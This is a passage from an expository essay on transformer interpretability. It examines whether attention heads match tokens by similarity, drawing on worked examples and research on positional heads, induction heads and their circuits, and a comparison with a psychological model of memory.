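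Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, found signs of this division of labour in Phi-1, a small model with 16 rotary frequencies. He averaged each head's queries and keys and measured the angle between the two averages in each rotary pair of dimensions. In the fastest pair, which turns by 1 radian per token, the heads with the longest vectors had angles of about 1 radian, so their scores from this pair peak at the previous token, as the recipe requires.

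Jonasson also examined one head that attends mostly to the current token and the few before it. One of its slow pairs completes less than half a turn over the whole context. When he left this pair out of the calculation, the scores for the nearest 50 or so tokens all rose by about the same amount, which would not change their relative weights. But at longer distances the remaining pairs returned at certain intervals to values close to those at the start, so the head would attend to distant tokens at those intervals. The calculation uses average vectors and ignores unusual tokens, but it shows the same failure in a trained head as in the eight-token text.

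### Positional heads in Gemma 7B

Barbero and colleagues found a previous-token head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, and heads in the first and last layers in which each token attends to itself. They call these heads purely positional. In most heads the query and key vectors are longest at the slow frequencies, but the positional heads differ in their use of the fastest ones. A first-layer head has no earlier layers to supply information about position, so that information must come from the rotary embeddings.

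To see how closely the previous-token head follows the recipe, they compared its scores with the largest possible value for queries and keys of the same lengths, which a pair reaches only if the two vectors point the same way after rotation. They reported these figures for seven consecutive tokens:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the previous token | 31.0 | 35.3 | 18.9 | 19.7 | 19.0 | 17.5 | 13.7 |
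| Score on the token itself | 3.3 | 5.2 | −1.5 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Largest possible score | 76.5 | 79.1 | 102.4 | 61.3 | 54.5 | 56.6 | 57.2 |

The scores on the previous token reach only 18% to 45% of the maximum, compared with about 70% to 80% in the first-layer head that attends to the current token. Barbero and colleagues expected a difference, since a previous-token head has to learn the one-step rotation for every frequency, while the other head only needs equal queries and keys. They describe the learned mechanism as strikingly similar to their recipe, which seems somewhat generous for the previous-token head. However, the head doesn't need perfect alignment. Even the smallest gap in score between the previous token and the current one, 10.6, gives the previous token about 40,000 times the weight.

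"Purely positional" also needs a qualification, because content affects how high the scores are, even though position determines which token scores highest. In the recipe, every token has the same query and key, but here the scores on the previous token vary from 13.7 to 35.3.

Another head in the same model combines the two kinds of information. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, which scores about 7. Otherwise it attends to the start token, which scores about 2, while other tokens score between 0 and −12. The fast frequencies detect a distance of one step, and a slow one separates the start token from the rest.

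Models also train better with positional information. Barbero and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters from scratch on Wikipedia. Perplexity was 4.86 without any position encoding and 4.46 with rotary embeddings. It fell to 4.44 when they stopped rotating the pairs of dimensions with the slowest quarter of the frequencies, which left those pairs free to match content at any distance. This last improvement is small and comes from models with a context of only 8,000 tokens, but it fits their view that models use fast frequencies for position and slow ones for meaning.

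### When position and content exclude each other

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, turned the contrast between position and content into a theorem. Let L(x, j) be the score that the last token gives to a vector x at position j. A head acts positionally on a text if the score depends only on the position, so that putting another token's vector there changes nothing:

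L(x_k, j) = L(x_j, j) for all earlier positions j and k.

A head acts symbolically if the score depends only on the vector, so that moving it changes nothing:

L(x_j, k) = L(x_j, j) for all earlier positions j and k.

By their exclusion principle, a head can do both only if it gives every earlier token the same score. More generally, the variance of the scores on the earlier tokens obeys

variance ≤ mean of [L(x_k, j) − L(x_j, j)]² + mean of [L(x_j, k) − L(x_j, j)]²,

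where the means run over all pairs of earlier positions. The first mean measures how far the head is from acting positionally, and the second how far it is from acting symbolically. If both are small, the scores are nearly equal and the head spreads its attention almost evenly.

The proof compares the actual scores at two random positions, L(x_j, j) and L(x_k, k). Replacing the vector at position j with x_k changes the first score by a positional deviation. Moving x_k to its own position then changes the score by a symbolic deviation and gives the second score. The inequality follows because the variance is half the mean squared difference between two independently chosen scores, and the square of a sum of two numbers is at most twice the sum of their squares.

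In the rotary version of the five-token example, the first mean is zero because the head ignores content. The scores on the four earlier tokens have a variance of about 64, so the second mean must be at least 64, and it is about 127. If a head concentrates its attention because of position alone, its scores must change when tokens move.

Under this principle, some heads are neither positional nor symbolic, such as Gemma's apostrophe head, for which both the token and its position matter. A head can act symbolically without matching similar tokens, for example by avoiding a country's own cities wherever they appear. Whether a head counts as symbolic also depends on how the model represents position. With sinusoidal vectors, position is part of x_j, so moving x_j carries its old position along. A perfect previous-token head in such a model therefore counts as symbolic, even though the words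 don't affect its scores.

Urrutia and colleagues used a measure for trained models that avoids this last difficulty, because it moves sentences in the prompt rather than vectors inside the model. They gave the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B a list of 256 sentences, each pairing a person's name with a favourite colour, and asked for one person's colour. They then swapped pairs of sentences and scored each head on whether its attention stayed in place (positional) or moved with the sentences (symbolic). Heads in early layers were mostly positional and heads in late layers mostly symbolic, and the two scores were negatively correlated across heads.

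They also scored each rotary frequency separately. Slow frequencies behaved symbolically and moderately fast ones positionally. Some heads scored high on both measures at the fastest frequencies, where their attention was close to uniform, as the theorem predicts. Models from the Qwen 2 and Llama 3 families showed the same link between frequency and behaviour.

These scores measure attention from the end of a long prompt to whole sentences much earlier in it. A previous-token head puts nearly all its attention on the token just before the end, which is outside the swapped sentences, so the experiment provides little evidence about such heads. It provides better evidence that position and content compete throughout a model.

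In a more controlled test, Urrutia and colleagues trained small models, with one head and one rotary angle, to return the symbol at a requested position. The models failed when the rotary angle was too small. In the models that succeeded, the keys of all symbols pointed in the same direction, as in the recipe for a previous-token head, and the query's angle encoded the requested position. In a second task, which required finding a symbol regardless of its position, large rotary angles hurt performance instead.

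### Why a similarity kernel selects the token itself

A simple argument shows that ordinary similarity cannot produce the scores of a previous-token head. Suppose that W is symmetric and positive semidefinite, and that every token has the same score s with itself. Since x^T W x is never negative, it is not negative for the difference between two tokens' vectors:

0 ≤ (x_i − x_j)^T W (x_i − x_j) = s + s − 2 score(i, j).

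Rearranging gives score(i, j) ≤ s. No other token can score higher than the token itself, and one can tie with it only if W maps both tokens' vectors to the same vector. The same limit holds in a rotary model if each token's query equals its key before the rotation and all these vectors have the same length. Barbero and colleagues set the query and key equal for this reason when they construct a head that attends to the current token.

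If self-scores differ, the same inequality gives score(i, j) ≤ (s_i + s_j)/2, where s_i is the score of token i with itself. The previous token can then outscore the current one, but only if the previous token has the higher self-score. For a head to attend one step back everywhere, self-scores would have to fall from each token to the next throughout the text.

The five-token example escapes the limit because its W is not symmetric, although x^T W x is never negative on the position vectors. The symmetric part of W gives the current token a score of 15.4 and the previous token 12.8, so on its own it would favour the current token. The antisymmetric part lets the head distinguish back from forward. It adds 7.2 to the previous token, raising its score to 20, and nothing to the current one. It would subtract 7.2 from the next token if the causal mask did not already hide that token.

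Because the mask already makes attention one-sided, a score that measures closeness can pick out the previous token, provided a token also can't attend to itself. The previous token is then the nearest one left. If W is 10 times the identity on the position vectors, the score is 10 times the sum of cos(θ(i − j)), which measures closeness. With the same two frequencies, the previous token scores 15.4 and the next best 5.6, so the previous token gets more than 99.9% of the weight. This is sharper than the shifted version, where the tokens on either side of the previous token also score high. Without a mask, the next token would be as close as the previous one, and the two would share the weight.

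Ordinary transformers let a token attend to itself. If we allow that here, the current token scores 20 and takes 99% of the weight in the five-token text. For the previous token to get most of the weight, the current token's score must be lower. A symmetric W can achieve this only if it is not positive semidefinite or if self-scores are unequal. For example, the score 10 cos(i − j) − 10 cos(2(i − j)) is symmetric in i and j. It is 0 for the current token, 9.6 for the previous one and at most 2.4 for the three before that, so the previous token again gets more than 99.9% of the weight. But the second term lowers the score for agreement, which is the opposite of similarity.

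Training can produce a head that attends to the previous token because its position vector is unlike that of the current token. The blog post *Sparse attention 4* describes a toy example with a 2×2 query-key matrix W. During training, the previous token's position vector moved away from those of the current token and the two earlier ones, until it had the opposite sign along the direction s = (1, 1). The learned matrix has s^T W s = −1.1, so opposite signs along s raise the attention score and matching signs lower it. The example has only four positions and two dimensions, so it doesn't show what large models usually do.

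### Is position a shared concept?

A defender of the similarity reading can reply that position is a concept like any other. On this view, the query at position 5 and the key at position 4 both represent "position 4", and the head matches them. The rotary recipe seems to support this, since the rotated query and the previous token's rotated key are the same vector.

The reply cannot be a defense of token-level similarity, because the words can change without changing which token the head selects. Whether it supports feature-level matching depends on where "position 4" comes from. The current token is at position 5, and the projections produce the step back to 4. Different projections would make the query coincide with the key two steps back, or seven. If coinciding after projection is enough to count as sharing a concept, then every one of these heads matches by shared concept, and the reply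 amounts to the formal inner-product reading. In the rotary recipe, the residual stream does not even need to contain a position for the two tokens to share. Before the rotation, the query and key need only have in common that each comes from some token.

A more modest version avoids this problem. Nearby positions are similar, and a previous-token head attends to a nearby position. One can state this similarity without using W, and it describes the head whose mask stops a token from attending to itself. But the scores from Gemma 7B are evidence against it as an account of that model's previous-token head. If closeness to the current position produced the scores, the current token would score highest, but its scores lie between −1.5 and 5.2, far below those of the previous token. Closeness fits the first-layer head that attends to the current token much better. That head gives the current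 token the highest score and the previous token a lower but still substantial one, such as 157 and 77 in one case.

The reply also does not support the idea that attention sorts tokens into groups, because the relation "is one step before" is not reflexive, symmetric or transitive. For example, the second "Aunt" attends to the full stop and the full stop attends to "waved", but the second "Aunt" does not attend to "waved". Linking each token to the one before it joins the whole text into a single chain, whatever the words mean. The head provides order by copying information about each token to the next position, where an induction head in a later layer can use it.

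## Induction heads and keys that describe the preceding token

In a model with a single attention layer, no later head can use the output of a previous-token head, so every head compares tokens as they enter the model. One-layer models therefore show how heads match on content without induction, and even this matching is hard to call similarity.

### Attending to what could come next

Let t_i be the vector for the token at position i before the first layer. If we ignore position, a first-layer head gives position j the score t_i^T W t_j, which depends only on the two tokens. Elhage and colleagues computed this score for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, using small attention-only models. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives about 2.5 billion pairs per head, so they searched for the largest scores.

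Most heads devoted much of their capacity to copying. Such a head attends from the current token to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next, then raises the probability of those tokens. In "Aunt Sally waved. Aunt", it could attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" because names often follow "Aunt". It would give "Sally" the same score in "Sally waved. Aunt", even though "Sally" does not follow "Aunt" there.

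Some heads did something similar for words that the tokenizer sometimes splits. "Ralph" is a single token after a space, but at the start of a paragraph it becomes "R" followed by "alph". These heads attended from "R" to an earlier, whole "Ralph" and raised the probability of "alph".

This is real matching on content, because anyone can find out which words tend to follow which by counting pairs in the training text, without consulting W. But the relation "often follows" isn't symmetric, since "Sally" often follows "Aunt" but seldom precedes it. The query and the key also carry different features. The query represents a word that a name often follows and the key represents a name, so the two are complementary more than similar.

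"In" and "keep" are even less related in content than "Aunt" and "Sally", yet Elhage and colleagues describe a head that attends from "in" to an earlier "keep" and raises the probability of "mind". The same head attends from "at" to "keep" and raises the probability of "bay". What it copies from "keep" can't depend on which token is attending, so it also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this type.

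"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" counted the copying heads by tabulating how much attending to each token favours each possible next token, then computing the eigenvalues of that table. An eigenvector is a combination of tokens that the table maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is the multiple. If it is positive, attending to those tokens makes the same tokens more likely. Random tables have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, so a head whose eigenvalues are mostly positive is probably copying. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying to a significant degree.

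### A second layer and a shifted key

A one-layer head can copy tokens that could come next, but it can't take into account which token followed the current one last time. For example, if letters stand for tokens, the earlier A is followed by B in "A B D C A" and by C in "D B A C A", so by that rule the next token should be B in the first text and C in the second. But B and C occupy the same positions in both texts, so a one-layer head gives them the same two scores in both and cannot favour B in one and C in the other. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) explain in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the score has to depend on the token before the attended one, whereas a single head computes its scores only from the attending token and the attended token.

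A previous-token head in an earlier layer removes the obstacle. Suppose that it puts all its weight one step back, and let M = W_O W_V be the matrix that turns the previous token's vector into what the head adds. The residual stream at position j is then

x_j = t_j + M t_{j−1}.

A softmax head only approximates exact attention to the previous token. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) lists the exact operation, as "predecessor", among the building blocks for hand-designed transformers, but only for versions of attention that give all the weight to the highest score.

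A head in the second layer computes its scores from these sums. Multiplying out x_i^T W x_j gives four terms:

score(i, j) = t_i^T W t_j + t_i^T W M t_{j−1} + (M t_{i−1})^T W t_j + (M t_{i−1})^T W M t_{j−1}.

The term t_i^T W t_j compares the two tokens themselves, as in a one-layer model. The term t_i^T W M t_{j−1} compares the current token with the token before the attended one. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the earlier head's output is part of the key. In (M t_{i−1})^T W t_j, the earlier head's output is part of the query, which is Q-composition. In the last term, it is part of both the query and the key.

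An induction head is a head whose K-composition term dominates and is large when t_i and t_{j−1} are the same token. This is possible because M can write the previous token's identity into directions of the residual stream that the current token's identity does not use. The key can then encode that the previous token was A without encoding that the current token is B.

To describe the term for whole vocabularies, let E be the matrix whose columns are the token vectors, and let N = E^T W M E. The entry of N for tokens a and b is the score that K-composition contributes when the current token is a and the attended token's predecessor is b. Elhage and colleagues write the term as

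Id ⊗ A(prev) ⊗ W,

where their W is the matrix N, not the query-key matrix alone. Id is the identity, and it means that the query side takes its token from the attending position itself. A(prev) is the attention pattern of the previous-token head, and it means that the key side takes its token from one step before the attended position. N then scores the pair.

Let S be a table with a row for each attending position and a column for each attended one, where each entry compares the tokens at those two positions using N. The K-composition term is S A(prev)^T, which is S with every column moved one place to the right.

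### The sequence A B C A

Suppose N is 5 for identical tokens and 0 for different ones, and the text is "A B C A". Comparing the last token with all four gives the row 5, 0, 0, 5. Shifting this row one place to the right gives 0, 5, 0, 0. The last A's match with itself moves to a fifth position, which doesn't exist yet.

The table compares a head that uses the unshifted row, and so matches tokens by their own identity, with an induction head:

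| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A |
| Preceding token | none | A | B | C |
| Score, own identity | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Weight, own identity | 49.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 49.7% |
| Score, induction | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight, induction | 0.7% | 98.0% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

If both heads copy what they attend to, the identity-matching head raises the probability of A, making "A B C A A" more likely. If the last token can't attend to itself, the head still copies A, because the first A then gets almost 99% of the weight. The induction head copies B, the token that followed A earlier. Token-level similarity fully describes the identity-matching head, but that head doesn't help predict the next token here.

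The first A in the example has no predecessor, and a previous-token head at the start of a text can attend only to its own position. It would then mark the first A as a token that follows an A, and the induction head would divide its attention between that A and B. A special start token, like the one in Elhage and colleagues' models, prevents this by giving the first A a predecessor. If the start token also gets a score of 0, the weight on B falls only to 97.4%.

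A match strength of 5 is enough for four tokens but not for long texts. With one match among 1,000 positions, B would get only 13% of the weight, and bringing it back to 98% would take a strength of about 10.8. The circuit also does not favor the most recent A. If one earlier A preceded B and another preceded D, the head would attend to B and D equally.

Replacing B with any other new token would leave every score in the table unchanged. Olsson and colleagues write that "information about the attended token itself is quite irrelevant" to where an induction head attends. They add in a footnote that this applies only to the query-key computation, since the head copies the attended token's identity.

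The query-key matrix of this head, W, is far from a similarity kernel. If each position has three entries for its own token and three for the preceding one, W has six rows and six columns. Its only nonzero entries are three 5s that link the own-token entries of the query to the preceding-token entries of the key. The symmetric part of W has three eigenvalues of 2.5 and three of −2.5, and any token that differs from its predecessor has a score of 0 with itself. The matrix N, however, is 5 times the identity, which is symmetric and positive semidefinite. The circuit does compare two tokens for sameness, but one of them is the token before the one the head attends to.

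### The circuit in a trained model

Elhage and colleagues looked for this circuit in a trained model with two attention layers. To find which heads work together, they measured how much of a first-layer head's output a second-layer head reads. For K-composition, the measure is

‖W M‖ / (‖W‖ ‖M‖),

where W is the query-key matrix of the second-layer head and M the output matrix of the first-layer head. The norm ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For Q-composition, W^T takes the place of W. They then subtracted the value to expect from random matrices. In the six-entry version of the "A B C A" circuit, the K-composition score before any subtraction is 0.58 and the Q-composition score is 0, because W reads the preceding-token entries only on the key side.

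Their published figure showed a very simple model, in which the only significant composition was K-composition between a single previous-token head and some of the second-layer heads, which they identified as induction heads. They later discovered that the figure was wrong because their software treated the Frobenius norm of a matrix product as unchanged when the last matrix is moved to the front. That move preserves the trace and the eigenvalues but can change the norm.

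The faulty calculation measured how much a head's query uses the directions that the earlier head writes to. This quantity is large for induction and hides most other kinds of composition. In the corrected figure, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but there is also other composition, contrary to the original claim. Two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, so their keys may describe more than one preceding token.

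A large composition score shows that one head reads another's output, but not how it uses that output. The norm is the same for N and −N, and a head with −N would avoid tokens that followed an earlier copy of the current one. Elhage and colleagues therefore applied the eigenvalue test to N as well. For all the induction heads, the eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive in both N and the table that describes copying. Although they had first noticed these heads because of their K-composition, they argue that the test isn't circular because a large product doesn't have to have positive eigenvalues, which seems right.

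Positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens match their own copies on average, because the eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries. If N were symmetric, all-positive eigenvalues would make it a similarity kernel, but N doesn't have to be symmetric. For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens, the matrix with rows (4, −3) and (2, −1) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet the second token gets a score of −1 with a copy of itself. Elhage and colleagues point out that such cases exist, and they treat the eigenvalue test as strong evidence of matching without calling it proof.

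Positive eigenvalues do not guarantee selective matching either. A matrix with 1.1 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else has only positive eigenvalues, but a head that used it would score a copy only slightly higher than any other token.

The heads' behaviour shows that they are selective, because they passed the test on repeated random tokens and a barely selective head could not have. Olsson and colleagues later defined induction heads by their behaviour on such sequences. In small attention-only models, how strongly a head showed this behaviour correlated well with the sum of the eigenvalues of the K-composition term.

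The heads follow this rule even when it gives the wrong answer. Olsson and colleagues compared models before and after induction heads formed, on the opening of a Harry Potter novel. The models became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier occurrences of "Mrs".

In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described a test of how much of a trained head the simple rule captures. Working with two-layer models, his group replaced a head's attention scores with idealised ones and measured how much of the head's contribution to prediction remained, compared with removing the head altogether. Exact attention to the previous token preserved 99% of the previous-token head's contribution. For the induction head,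 attention only to the start token and to exact matches of the current token preserved about 65%. Adding matches of the last two tokens preserved another 10%.

About a quarter of the induction head's contribution therefore came from something other than exact matches of one or two tokens. Scherlis doesn't identify all of it, though he mentions that the head's copying extends to some tokens with similar meanings. He also found that K-composition with the previous-token head dominated the induction head's scores. The previous-token head moved each token's identity into a new set of directions, and the induction head's query-key matrix translated it back, as the circuit requires.

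### Matching random vectors

Words are an awkward material for studying induction, because a model can complete "Aunt" with "Sally" from memory as well as from the text. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, removed words altogether. Each token in their task is a vector of random numbers, such as 16 independent draws from a normal distribution. The last vector, e, is a noisy copy of one earlier vector at a random position m:

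e = C e_m + noise.

In the experiments, C is the identity matrix divided by a constant. With a constant of 1.44, each entry of e has a correlation of 0.69 with the corresponding entry of e_m, the matching vector. The model has to output a fixed linear transformation of e_{m+1}, the vector that came after e_m.

The values of e_{m+1} don't identify it as the right vector to attend to, because it is independent of e and has the same distribution as all the other vectors. The model can't memorise pairs, because every example contains new vectors. A head that attended to the vectors most similar to e would attend to e_m or to e itself and copy the wrong vector.

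Gonon and colleagues trained a two-layer model with the Llama 3 design and nine heads per layer for 1,000 steps, on sequences with eight vectors before the last one. At step 120, no head scored much higher than in an untrained model as either a previous-token head or an induction head. By step 200, heads in the first layer attended to the previous vector and heads in the second layer attended to the vector after the match. The error dropped sharply at the same time. The learning rate was still rising until step 200, so the exact timing may reflect the training schedule. Harder versions of the task produced later and more gradual transitions.

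The result held for models with up to 32 layers and for sequences of up to 1,024 vectors. Training failed in some settings, but every model that solved the task had both kinds of head. Models with one layer never solved it. Olsson and colleagues had seen a similar change in language models, where induction heads formed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training in every model with more than one layer.

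The circuit also transferred to other data to some extent. Gonon and colleagues froze everything between the input and output layers and retrained only those two layers on images of handwritten characters. Each example showed two characters with arbitrary labels, then repeated one of the characters, and the model had to give its label. The model reached 90% accuracy with at most a third of the computation needed to train from scratch. The new input layer could reshape the characters to suit the old circuit, so this result is weaker evidence of a general mechanism than success with an unchanged model would be.

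In a simplified version of the task, the last vector is an exact copy of e_m, and the researchers fix the first layer as a perfect previous-token head. This is equivalent to shifting the keys by one position, so the weight on position j comes from the score e_{j−1}^T W e. Only W remains to train. For the head to succeed, e_m has to outscore every other predecessor e_k by a clear margin:

margin = (e_m − e_k)^T W e.

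In runs that reached a very small error, W and the margins kept growing, and nearly all the attention moved to the correct position. This corresponds to raising the match strength in the "A B C A" example, where more strength always means more weight on B. Gonon and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, W approaches the direction of the smallest matrix that achieves a margin of at least 1 on every training example. The theorem applies only to runs in which the error approaches zero, and in some experiments W came close to this direction without clearly reaching it.

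These experiments are good evidence that induction doesn't require the attending token to resemble the attended one. They are less informative about whether the current token must resemble the attended token's predecessor, because the task always made those two alike. The task's definition would also allow C to be, for example, a scaled rotation, in which case e need not resemble its match. In principle, W could learn the rotation, and the same two heads would then solve the task by pairing dissimilar vectors.

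### How large a one-layer model would have to be

Although no head in a one-layer model can be an induction head, a one-layer model might still solve the same task by some other method. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that it would have to be very large. Their task is to output, for every token, whatever followed its most recent earlier occurrence. Size is the product of the number of heads h, the number of entries m in the vectors and the number of bits p used to store each entry. For texts of length n, a one-layer model needs

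h · m · p ≥ c n,

for some constant c > 0. Two layers need only a fixed number of heads and entries, with a precision that grows like the logarithm of n, provided that the vocabulary is no larger than n. The requirement for one layer is exponentially greater in this sense, since n is exponential in log n.

The proof turns the model into a way of sending messages. Alice has a list of k bits, f_1 to f_k. Bob wants to know one of them, but Alice doesn't know which, and only she can send a message. She has to send at least k bits, because otherwise two different lists would produce the same message and Bob could not tell them apart.

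Now suppose that a one-layer model can do the task, and give it the text

e_1 f_1 e_2 f_2 … e_k f_k ?

Bob chooses the tokens e_1 to e_k, putting a question mark just before the bit he wants and a 0 everywhere else. The text ends with a question mark, so the model's final output is the bit that followed the earlier question mark, which is the one Bob wants.

The output of each head at the last position is a weighted average of values. Each of Alice's tokens contributes a weight and a value that depend only on that token, its position and the final question mark. For each head, Alice can therefore combine her tokens' contributions into one average vector and one total weight without knowing Bob's tokens. Sending these numbers for h heads takes about h · m · p bits. Bob adds the contributions of his own tokens, computes the model's output and reads his bit from it. Since the message must contain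 at least k bits and n = 2k + 1, the bound follows.

Sanford and colleagues allow queries and keys to be any functions of a token and its position, so their bound applies whether a head matches similar tokens, matches opposites or follows no recognisable rule. A single layer is limited because each token's contribution is fixed without regard to its neighbours. A second layer removes this limit because its keys can depend on the preceding token. The theorem is therefore not evidence against similarity as such, since an efficient two-layer solution can compare tokens exactly once each key describes the preceding token.

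A one-layer model of roughly the required size could solve the task without any matching. If each position has its own entry in the value vector, a head that attends evenly to the whole text outputs a vector that lists every token in the text. In the proof, any function can turn this vector into an answer, so the function can simply look the answer up.

The bound also barely constrains models of ordinary size. Elhage and colleagues typically used 12 heads with 64 entries each and texts of up to 2,048 tokens. At 16 bits per entry, the product of heads, entries and bits is 12,288, six times the maximum text length. Unless the constant c is large, which Sanford and colleagues leave open, the theorem doesn't rule out a solution at that size. The comparison of "A B D C A" with "D B A C A" better explains why one-layer models have no induction heads, because it applies to a single head of any size.

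Heads in two layers can also perform induction without keys that describe the preceding token. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a circuit in which an earlier head attends to previous copies of the current token and retrieves their position. The induction head then uses Q-composition to move that position forward by one and attend there. This circuit needs positional information in the residual stream, and the forum post *Induction heads* suggests that it forms less easily than the K-composition version because it has to do arithmetic on positions.

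## The reply that induction is similarity between contexts

A defender of the similarity reading can accept the whole account of the induction circuit and still call it an example of similarity. In "Aunt Sally waved. Aunt", the model is predicting the word after the second "Aunt". On this view, the head attends to "Sally" because "Sally" also follows "Aunt" and so shares a context with the missing word. The similarity is between the contexts, and the words themselves need not resemble each other.

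The query carries "the current token is Aunt" and the key carries "the previous token was Aunt". These can be read as the same feature, because the query also describes the next slot, and "Aunt" is the token before that slot. Anyone can name this shared feature without consulting W, so the reply is a real claim that the query and key match at the level of features.

Kernel smoothing makes it stronger. An estate agent gives weight to a past sale because the house resembles the one in question, and nobody expects the price to resemble a house. In an induction head, the preceding token t_{j−1} corresponds to the house and the token t_j that followed it corresponds to the price. If the head copies tokens unchanged, its output is

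output(i) = [sum over j of k(t_i, t_{j−1}) t_j] / [sum over j of k(t_i, t_{j−1})],

where k measures the resemblance of two tokens. If k is large for identical tokens and negligible for others, the output is a list of frequencies. In "A B C A B D A E A", the earlier copies of A preceded B twice and E once, so the output at the last A is two-thirds B and one-third E. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, prove that gradient descent can train a simplified two-layer model to compute very nearly these frequencies.

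Olsson and colleagues describe a "nearest neighbor" version of induction, in which the earlier token only has to be similar to the current one in some space, rather than identical. They suggest that such circuits perform most in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text.

### Recall by similar context in a model of human memory

The contextual maintenance and retrieval model (CMR), a psychological theory of memory, works much as the defender describes. In a free-recall experiment, people study a list of words one at a time and then recall them in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to recall another they studied at about the same time, more often a later word than an earlier one. CMR explains both tendencies by similarity between contexts. Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, argue that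 CMR has much the same structure as an induction circuit.

CMR keeps a context vector c that changes gradually as words arrive:

c_j = ρ c_{j−1} + β r_j.

Here r_j is what word j contributes, β sets how fast the context changes, and ρ keeps the length of c at 1. In the simplest version, a word contributes its own vector during study. The model stores each word together with the context just before it, c_{j−1}. During recall, the model retrieves the latest word's own vector, the context in which the person studied it, or a mixture of the two, and adds the result to the current context. CMR then compares the updated context with all the stored ones, and the word with the most similar stored context is the most likely to be recalled next.

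This matches the defence closely. A stored context describes what came before a studied word, and the updated context describes what comes before the word the person is about to recall. The two vectors are compared by an inner product, with no matrix between them.

The table shows where the step forward comes from. It gives the inner product of the retrieved vector with each stored context when every word is different and β is 0.7, a value for which Ji-An and colleagues get human-like recall. Position 0 is the earlier copy of the current word, and position 1 is the word after it. The figures exclude what remains of the context from before the retrieval.

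| Retrieved vector | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word itself | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Its old context | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Half of each | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.36 |

If CMR retrieves only the old context, the scores peak at the earlier copy itself, as expected from a similarity kernel with equal self-scores, and fall off equally in both directions. The forward step comes from the word's own vector, which is present only in the contexts of later words because it entered the context after the word appeared. If β is 1, the context contains only the latest word, and the first row becomes 1 for the next word and 0 elsewhere. CMR then recalls the list in its original order, as an exact induction head would.

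Ji-An and colleagues map CMR onto the Q-composition version of the circuit, in which the first head retrieves the position of the current token's earlier copy. They match CMR's context vector to a position vector, so retrieving an old context corresponds to retrieving an old position, and comparing contexts corresponds to what the induction head does.

| | Query carries | Key carries | What supplies the step forward |
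|---|---|---|---|
| K-composition circuit | Current token | Previous token | The previous-token head |
| Q-composition circuit | Position of the earlier copy | Position of the attended token | The induction head's query-key matrix |
| CMR | Context after the current word | Context before the studied word | The update of the context |

The mapping is imperfect at the point that matters most to the defence. In the Q-composition circuit, the query carries one position and the best key carries the next, so W has to account for the shift of one position, as it does in a previous-token head with sinusoidal positions. In CMR, the context has already moved forward before the comparison, so the query and key are alike. Ji-An and colleagues note this difference in a footnote. CMR is therefore a better example of similarity between contexts than the transformer circuit they compare it with. The K-composition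 circuit is closer to CMR in this respect, because its shift also happens before the comparison.

They also measured attention in GPT-2 small and eleven other models, using a prompt of 100 common words in random order, repeated once in the same order. From each word in the second list, they averaged a head's attention scores on the words up to five positions before or after its earlier copy. In the GPT-2 head with the clearest induction pattern, scores were higher within two positions of the earlier copy than four or more positions away, and higher after it than before it. Human recall shows the same two tendencies. However, a head that gave a high score only to the word right after the earlier copy would also pass both comparisons, so the results don't show that the head responds to degrees of similarity between contexts.

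The fitted curves are more informative. Ji-An and colleagues fitted CMR to each head's average scores and measured the remaining error. For the 20 strongest induction heads across the twelve models, the average error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of adjustable parameters. They divide the squared error by a variance. If this is the variance across positions, a flat line would score about 1, so the bell curves explained almost nothing. That would be odd, because a narrow bell curve centred on the next word should fit an induction head well. The difference in error may be due more to how the bell curves were fitted than to how well CMR describes the heads.

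CMR also closely fitted a duplicate-token head, which attends to the earlier copy of the current token rather than to the token after that copy, so a good fit doesn't show that a head performs induction. Removing the 10% of heads that CMR fitted best usually harmed in-context learning more than removing random heads. But Ji-An and colleagues caution that other heads may compensate for the missing ones, and that some other property of the removed heads could explain the effect. They also leave open whether CMR describes the mechanism in larger models. The results support a resemblance in behaviour, but a K-composition circuit would probably produce a similar curve if its first head attended to the last few tokens instead of only the previous one.

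A graded match does fit the idea of context better than an all-or-nothing match on one token. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that, in ordinary prose, attention in a 7-billion-parameter model rises with the length of the matching context, which is some evidence for a graded match.

### Models that fill in a blank

The defence relies on comparing the attended token with a slot that doesn't yet exist in the text. Masked diffusion language models provide a more direct test, because the slot is part of their input. These models start from a text with blanks and fill them in over several steps, using the tokens on both sides. Each blank has its own position and residual stream vector, but all blanks start with the same token vector. A blank's query therefore can't get a neighbouring word's identity from the blank's own token.

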